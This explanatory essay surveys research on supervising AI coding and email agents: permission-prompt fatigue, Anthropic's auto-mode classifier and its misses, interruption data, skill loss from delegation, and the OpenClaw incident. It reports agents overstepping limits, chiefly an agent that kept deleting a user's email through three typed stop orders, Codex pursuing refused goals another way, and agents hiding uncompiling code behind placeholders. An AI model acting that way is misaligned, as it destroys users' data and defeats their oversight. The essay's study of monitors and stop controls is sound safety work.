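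Many of these actions only read files, which doesn't require approval. If half of all the actions require approval and each careful review takes 15 seconds, the user spends five minutes reviewing actions in a typical session. A single request that sets off 100 actions takes twelve and a half minutes to review. The user also has to stay nearby, because the agent waits for each answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee said that answering prompts defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

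Spending 15 seconds reading a prompt carefully is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 15 seconds of repair work on average. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 would cause damage that takes two hours to repair. Approving every prompt unread would lead to an average of about 7 seconds of repair work per prompt, so careful reading wastes time even for someone who never misses anything. If the damage would take 40 hours to repair, the average rises to 144 seconds, and reading is well worth it. The same developer could reasonably approve prompts unread on a hobby project and read every one on a company's live database. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

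Reading a permission prompt doesn't always reveal the danger. In 31 of the 290 user reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

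### Approving 97% of prompts

People who see many prompts gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work.

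A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them asked for something useful and harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Rejecting a plan is also milder than rejecting a command, because it lets the user keep planning and say what to change, so some of the 39% must be ordinary requests for revision.

Still, the gap matches how people and the agent divide decisions. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan also takes less effort to judge than a command, which arrives among dozens of others and may be hard to read. The plan arrives once, in plain language, when the person can still change the whole job with one sentence.

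Users who tire of prompts can turn many of them off at once. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission checks.

Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests all looked alike. The researchers therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A tired person may approve a request without wanting the tool to learn to approve the same thing automatically next time.

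### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how often people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

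Testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

People were no better at catching what the automated check missed. Testers stopped 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring both a person and the automated check to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

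Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so they might have read the prompts less closely than someone who could lose a week's work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a threat to their own code, but it does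 show that people can answer a prompt without taking it in.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people were much more alert. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

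Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of them deserved a second thought, and a session took about 11 minutes. A developer, by contrast, may see one bad command among hundreds of cryptic ones. Yan's actions were also less clear-cut than a dangerous command. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport without being asked, and they may have been right. Still, the contrast suggests that people can review requests when there are few of them and they are readable and often worth refusing.

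Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself help people stop more excessive actions. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions and left people to decide the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. This group stopped 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that saw all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule protects people only if they then refuse the excessive action, and this group approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they stopped only about 40%. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

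### An automated check in place of the prompt

Auto mode passes most permission decisions to a second AI model, called the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written. It then lets the agent read files and, with some exceptions, edit files in the project folder. The classifier decides almost everything else, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network.

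The classifier judges what an action would do and whether the user has authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks the actions it flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic, but it also let more bad actions through.

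The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

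When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries another approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action at one of these prompts. Users can also write rules that force a prompt for particular commands.

When a user blocks one action, an agent may still pursue the same goal another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected the refusals. The researchers want tools to let people reject a whole approach as well as a single step.

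In auto mode, a user can do this to some extent by typing an instruction such as "don't push", which the classifier then enforces. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the transcript each time, so unlike a written rule, the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens the transcript of a long session.

The check also wouldn't have saved the programmer's fix in the free-delivery example. Adding the members' discount was an ordinary edit inside the project folder, so the classifier wouldn't have checked it. In manual mode, the agent would at least have had to ask before changing the file. Auto mode does give more protection against commands that discard uncommitted work, because the classifier blocks them by default.

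Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except in organisations that use a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

Anthropic compared the two methods in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by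 hand. If people do that, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if they review well.

Cursor has a similar system, which Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe as more a matter of degree than on or off. A small classifier reviews actions that the user's rules or a sandbox don't already cover. Unlike Anthropic's, it can open files before deciding. This deals with one kind of uninformative prompt, because the classifier can read a script the agent wants to run instead of judging it by its name.

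Cursor's classifier also sends its reasons back to the agent, which can often find a safer route. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak made the system the default for new users and, like Anthropic, argue that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. They report how often the system interrupts users, but not how many harmful actions it lets through.

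### When people interrupt

Without prompts, a person can still stop the agent partway through. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often people did so before auto mode existed. It also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

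More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

Anthropic sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause, with Claude doing the sorting. The most common reasons were:

| Why people interrupted the agent | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
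| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had received enough help to continue on their own | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

The 7% who wanted to take the next step themselves wanted, for example, to test something or to commit or deploy the code. Together with those who no longer needed help, they account for about one interruption in seven. So some people take work back from an agent. But the figures leave out edits people make while the agent is running or idle, and they don't measure how many people wanted to take over but decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

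The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These stops save people from watching for the moment when their opinion matters. Auto mode now nudges the agent to keep working without such questions unless the user's request depends on them, so removing permission prompts may also remove some questions that people would have wanted to answer.

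Anthropic also looked beyond Claude Code at programs that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper limits, because a manual check showed that Anthropic's classifier had sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved.

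### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic interprets the field study's results as showing a change of strategy. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users supervise when it does more good. One correction to a mistaken approach can do more good than 40 approvals of harmless commands. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 70.1% said they supervise more closely when the work is important or risky.

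People may also have stopped checking because checking took too long. In the same survey, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% said they sometimes skip its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would test the code and ship it without reading any of it, and another described "just cross[ing] my fingers".

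Approvals and interruptions protect against different mistakes. Someone who notices the agent rebuilding the wrong part of a program can stop it after two minutes and lose two minutes' work. But a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can press Escape. More interruptions can make up for fewer approvals in the first case but not the second.

In the programs built by other companies, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If Claude Code's share were similar, asking a person about only the irreversible actions would mean roughly one prompt every three sessions, given a typical session of 40 actions. People might well read prompts that rare, provided the software could identify those actions correctly and describe their effects plainly. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

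The rise from 5% to 9% is weak evidence of better supervision. Someone who approves actions one at a time can also correct the agent by refusing a request, which the study doesn't count as an interruption. If a turn contains five prompts and the user refuses 3% of prompts, as in the August figures, about 14% of turns would include at least one refusal. A new user who refused in 14% of turns and interrupted in another 5% would step in during 19% of turns, compared with 9% for an experienced user who approved everything and only interrupted. The numbers come from different periods and the five prompts are a guess, but the example shows that interruptions could nearly double while people corrected the agent less often overall.

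The experienced users may also have differed from newcomers from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it by then. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings then pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

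Interruption counts don't show whether a person who doesn't interrupt is watching closely and sees nothing wrong, or isn't watching. The designers in Son and colleagues' study watched without stepping in during most of CLEO's runs, and the field study would not have counted that attention. The counts also don't show whether people stepped in at the right time or how many mistakes they missed, and an interruption because the agent was slow counts the same as one that saves a week's work.

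Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have supervised well and found less to correct in a better agent, or they may have supervised less when the agent happened to need less. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant harmless mistakes in the real projects of consenting developers, including some that appear halfway through a long run, and compare how many each group of developers catches.

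### Finding errors in the agent's record

Someone who supervises an agent by stepping in has to notice when something is wrong, often from a long record of its actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, worked in a web browser and kept screenshots and a written account of every step.

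In the first study, participants used the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

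The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. The study used different tasks for each design, so the comparison is only rough.

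People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart contributed to this because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not that the agent had carried one of them out badly. A list of assumptions gives people something more specific to disagree with. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price.

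The third study gave participants the full record plus a checklist that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%) with the checklist and 35 (72.9%) without it.

The detailed results imply that even this small gain of two correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. They caught no more errors, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence in it rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to this rise, because the checklist showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if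 it wasn't.

A better record can save time for people who already check carefully, but it can also reassure those who don't. Participants could use the browser freely, and many checked the agent's answer by doing the task themselves, which may partly explain why the two versions produced such similar accuracy. Several said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

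## Losing the knowledge needed to work without the agent

Many participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies checked the agent's answer by doing the task themselves. This check works only for someone who still knows how to do the task. A person who has left such tasks to an agent for a year may have forgotten how to do them, and a newcomer may never have learned.

This worry long predates coding agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves the operators of an industrial plant with two jobs, watching the system and taking over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice both jobs need. A skilled operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. An operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over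 when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

People recall best what they use often, so knowledge they stop using fades. Bainbridge also argued that this sort of knowledge develops only through use, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. In 1983, most of the people monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge wrote that the plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation of operators wouldn't have.

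### How delegation could feed itself

A person who delegates learns less about the work. Acting directly then takes longer, which makes delegating more attractive the next time. In the label example, one programmer found the place to edit in 10 seconds and the other needed 60. A few months of delegating could slow the first programmer to the speed of the second.

Suppose the search time doubles with every month in which the programmer doesn't open the file. The programmer stopped editing by hand only to avoid the trouble of keeping the agent informed. If a new version of the tool removes that trouble after one month, an edit by hand takes 30 seconds, compared with 57 for asking, and the programmer goes back to editing. If the new version arrives after three months, an edit by hand takes 90 seconds, and the programmer keeps asking because the search now takes too long.

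One slow search might be enough to break the habit of asking the agent. It would take 33 seconds longer than asking, but if it brought the search time back down to 10 seconds, making the next edit in that file directly would be 37 seconds quicker than asking. A programmer who compares only the times for the current edit will never do the slow search.

These numbers are invented, and the loop exists only if delegating reduces what people learn and if knowing less slows them down.

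### Learning a new library with and without help

The best evidence on the first point is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write first a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

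All participants had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio, without using AI.

People with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and people without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. On the quiz, according to Anthropic, the averages were 50% with the assistant and 67% without. (The paper's own figure, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.)

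The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The typical participant without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, while the typical participant with it ran into one. Debugging is also the skill a programmer needs most when taking over from an agent that has made a mistake.

The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
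|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by delegating everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

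The twelve people in the first three rows scored about 69% on average, about the same as people without the assistant. The other twelve averaged about 33%, so their half of the group accounted for the whole loss. Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything and scored 26 percentage points higher.

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the results don't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn to begin with. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

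Four people started by asking questions and gradually moved to full delegation. This looks like a small example of the loop, but time pressure would explain it just as well, since the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember months later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested students again after two days. Students with AI did better on a programming task (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed, so the students with AI had learned less from the task but didn't forget it any faster.

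### Does knowing less make direct work slower?

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent instead of a chat assistant. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

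The students with the agent finished sooner and their games met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Reviewing the agent's changes helped somewhat, but even students who accepted changes one file at a time understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group.

Then everyone had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did at least as well as the others, because the agent had given them better code to start from. But when Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions had worked equally well, the ones who had used the agent did worse. So the loss of understanding did hurt their performance, but the quality of the agent's code made up for it.

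A three-file game is easy to search in full, so not understanding its code matters less than it would in a large project. The students seem to have been aware of the tradeoff. They reported understanding their code less well but still preferred the agent, and one rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a clearer drop in performance when they took the AI away. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, 585 people worked on 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. The group that had used AI solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for the others. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.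 People who had asked for answers also skipped more problems. However, skipping had no penalty in the experiment, and a programmer whose project is broken has more reason to persist.

Evidence from ordinary work is less alarming. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they started working with agents. Their coding effort stayed stable and their testing improved. Their code reviews became quicker and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects that didn't use agents. These measures cover what developers submit, though, and someone can submit well-tested code without understanding it.

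Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. But they reported almost no change in how often they solved hard problems independently.

### Tasks that developers would rather not do unaided

Knowledge can also fade because people stop wanting to work without AI. The research organisation METR (2026) encountered this reluctance while trying to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. In early 2025, it had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

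Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others didn't want to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

This made the measurement unreliable. In the new data, AI saved returning developers an estimated 18% of their time and new ones 4%, but both estimates were compatible with no saving. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, since the tasks where AI helps most were the most likely to be missing from the data.

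METR attributes this reluctance to work without AI mainly to developers expecting AI to save them more time. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A developer could make that choice without having lost any skill, and these developers typically had ten years' experience. But the choice also means less practice, so it could still start a loop in which developers lose skill and rely on AI more.

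Shen and Tamkin had similar trouble in their pilot studies. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The participants were paid online workers who had a reason to finish quickly. The researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings.

Researchers could test whether developers are losing skill by assigning the same people comparable tasks every few months, without AI and without letting them choose the tasks. If delegating erodes skill, and that loss leads to more delegating, the developers who delegate most should slow down most.

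### Half a million lines in 11 days

When agents produce enough code, even an expert can't know all of it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes directing the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. One engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days with about 64 copies of Claude running at its peak. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

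The change added just over a million lines. At one second a line, reading them would take 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner read many of them, but mostly controlled the work by other means, including a written guide to translating each Zig pattern, a trial on three files, and two separate AI reviewers for each change. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, then had to pass on every platform.

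When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, the agents were replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and writing long comments to explain their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours, which editing the files by hand probably wouldn't have achieved.

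But Sumner could give good instructions partly because of earlier work by hand. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year without language models, and learned from an earlier translation that it was better to convert everything at once than piece by piece. The new code also follows the old so closely that, according to Sumner, anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. Like the plants in 1983, the project depends on skills that people acquired before the automation. An engineer who joins now and never writes any of the code will have to acquire those skills some other way.

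Knowing the old code could also mislead programmers. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran a step written inside a check, while Rust removed the check from the released program, along with the step. A programmer who knew only Zig could easily have missed the difference.

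Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. A translation is also unusually easy to supervise because people can check the new program against the old one, which they can't do for a new feature.

### Asking for an explanation instead of a change

Agents can also make direct work quicker. The programmer who needs a minute to find the label can ask the agent where it is. Typing the question takes 15 seconds, waiting takes 10 and making the change takes 10, so the edit takes 35 seconds, compared with 57 if the agent does everything. The programmer also sees where the label is, which should make the next edit faster. But this helps only if the tool handles manual edits well. If the programmer still has to tell the agent about the edit and sometimes repair it, the total rises to 111 seconds.

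*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 19 of 20 practitioners interviewed said they try to understand unfamiliar work before delegating it, and 15 of them ask AI to explain it. In the accompanying survey, 64% of respondents reported significant learning benefits from AI, and the same percentage named skill degradation as a problem. The same person might learn a new language from an agent while getting worse at debugging in an old one.

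An explanation doesn't guarantee understanding, though. In the browser game experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored about 64% on questions about it, no better than those who just pasted in the requirements. They may have asked because they were already lost. Anderson (2026), in *ChatGPT*, watched ten advanced students extend a sizable program they didn't know, five of them with AI. When they got stuck, AI sometimes helped them get going again and sometimes made it harder. The people in the Trio experiment who asked only about concepts had to use the answers immediately in their own code, which may be why they retained the explanations.

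### The case for writing some code by hand

Jarett Malouf, a software engineer, asks in *Stack Underflow* (2026) how people can manage work they are forgetting how to do. One answer is to keep doing some of it. Osmani argues in *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026) that programmers used to get practice just by writing code and now have to seek it out. Osmani advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before prompting, predict what might fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand.

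Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they would otherwise get the least practice. The FAA's advice that pilots sometimes fly whole arrivals by hand follows the same reasoning. A programmer could practice by writing the first example of each kind of component and leaving the rest to the agent, then use their own example as a standard for judging the agent's versions.

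The usual reply is that people have always relied on tools they don't understand. Most programmers can't read the machine instructions a compiler makes from their code, and hardly anyone thinks they have lost control of their programs as a result. One student in the browser game experiment asked what the point was of learning all this "when the AI can build it out for you". Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect remembering a language's exact syntax to matter less in future, and left it out of their quiz.

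The comparison with compilers only partly holds, because a request to an agent leaves much more open than code does. Code determines what the compiled program should do, and if the program misbehaves, the programmer can correct the code and recompile it. But "Add a members' discount" doesn't specify whether an order of $52 that the discount reduces to $47 still gets free delivery. The agent will choose, and someone has to read the code or test that case to find out what it chose. A programmer can do this without remembering much syntax, but has to know that the discount could affect free delivery.

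Nobody yet knows how much practice it takes to keep that kind of judgement. None of these experiments compared programmers who write a tenth of their code by hand with programmers who write none.

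## An inbox agent that did not obey a typed stop, and rules for a separate stop control

Someone who has forgotten how to do an agent's work can still tell it to stop, but the agent may not obey. In February 2026, Summer Yue's AI agent started deleting her email. Yue directs alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The agent kept going despite three typed orders to stop, until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut the agent down.

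The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on a computer and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can open files, run commands and manage email. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone.

### How the agent lost its instruction

Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported that Yue had practised for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before giving the agent her real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email in some other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

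A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Both the conversation and the emails the agent reads count toward that limit. When the text reaches the limit, OpenClaw replaces older text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction was lost in the process.

That explains why the agent stopped waiting for approval, but not fully why it started deleting. The summary may have kept the task of archiving old email but dropped the exception for this inbox. Another instruction may also have encouraged the agent to act. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed something.

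Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept posting the commands it was running. One included a note to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list, and another note read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

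Yue later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so much of the damage was probably reversible. The agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting.

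Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success had made her overconfident. The agent had followed the instruction in the toy inbox, but that inbox was too small to test whether the instruction would survive compaction.

### Why the typed messages didn't work

A typed message can stop an agent in two ways. The language model can read it and decide to stop, or the software around the model can recognise it and end the run without involving the model.

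Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" was already hard-coded into OpenClaw. But the software looks for exact phrases, and hers were probably not yet on the list. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of her wordings now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. So the single word "stop" might have worked where "STOP OPENCLAW" did not, though few people would think to try a shorter command while an agent was deleting their email.

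The match still has to be exact, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list. This is reasonable, because software that reacted to "stop" anywhere in a message would also end the run when someone typed "don't stop until you've finished".

Any other message has no effect until the model reads it. In early 2026, OpenClaw's default setting held new messages until the current run ended. If Yue hadn't changed that setting, the model may not have received her orders while it was deleting. A copy of the changelog at changelogs-info shows that the default changed in late April, and OpenClaw now tries to deliver messages during the run. Even so, OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that the software finishes all the commands the model has just requested, then adds the new message to the transcript, where the model reads it before choosing its next step.

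In an example with invented numbers, an agent is moving 400 old emails to the trash at two per second. The user notices after 30 seconds and needs 5 more to type a message.

| How the stop takes effect | Emails trashed by then |
|---|---|
| The software recognises the phrase and ends the run at once | 70 |
| The model reads the message after the current batch of 20 | 80 |
| The user takes 60 seconds to reach the computer and ends the process | 180 |
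| The model reads the message after a single command that loops through all 400 | 400 |
| The software holds the message until the run is over | 400 |

The 80 in the second row also depends on the model obeying. The model might take "Do not do that" to mean only its last command and try a different one.

### Controls outside the agent

Ending the processes on the Mac mini worked regardless of what the model had read. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox would have the same advantage, because the agent could keep running but could no longer delete emails. Google lets people use a phone to remove an app's access to their account, so Yue might have been able to do this without running to the Mac mini.

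The hard-coded "stop" doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it is part of a program on the same computer as the agent. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's media and technology regulator, points out that OpenClaw by default has the same file access as the user who installed it. An agent with that much access might be able to change the program that is supposed to stop it. IMDA therefore recommends putting kill switches on a separate layer that the agent can't reach or modify. There is no evidence that Yue's agent tried to avoid being stopped.

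Even a stop that works may leave commands that the agent started running in the background. OpenClaw's help page gives a separate instruction for ending those, which the user has to ask the agent to carry out. Yue avoided this problem by ending everything.

Stopping is also only one of several ways to intervene, and each has its own costs:

| | Work lost | Damage left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing: the agent waits and can resume | The waiting time, plus any rechecking if files have changed | Whatever it has done, including half-finished steps |
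| Redirecting: the agent continues with new instructions | Only the parts that no longer fit | The same, plus anything it does before it reads the instructions |
| Stopping: the run ends | Unsaved progress, and sometimes the agent's other jobs | Whatever it has done, with no agent left to finish the current step |
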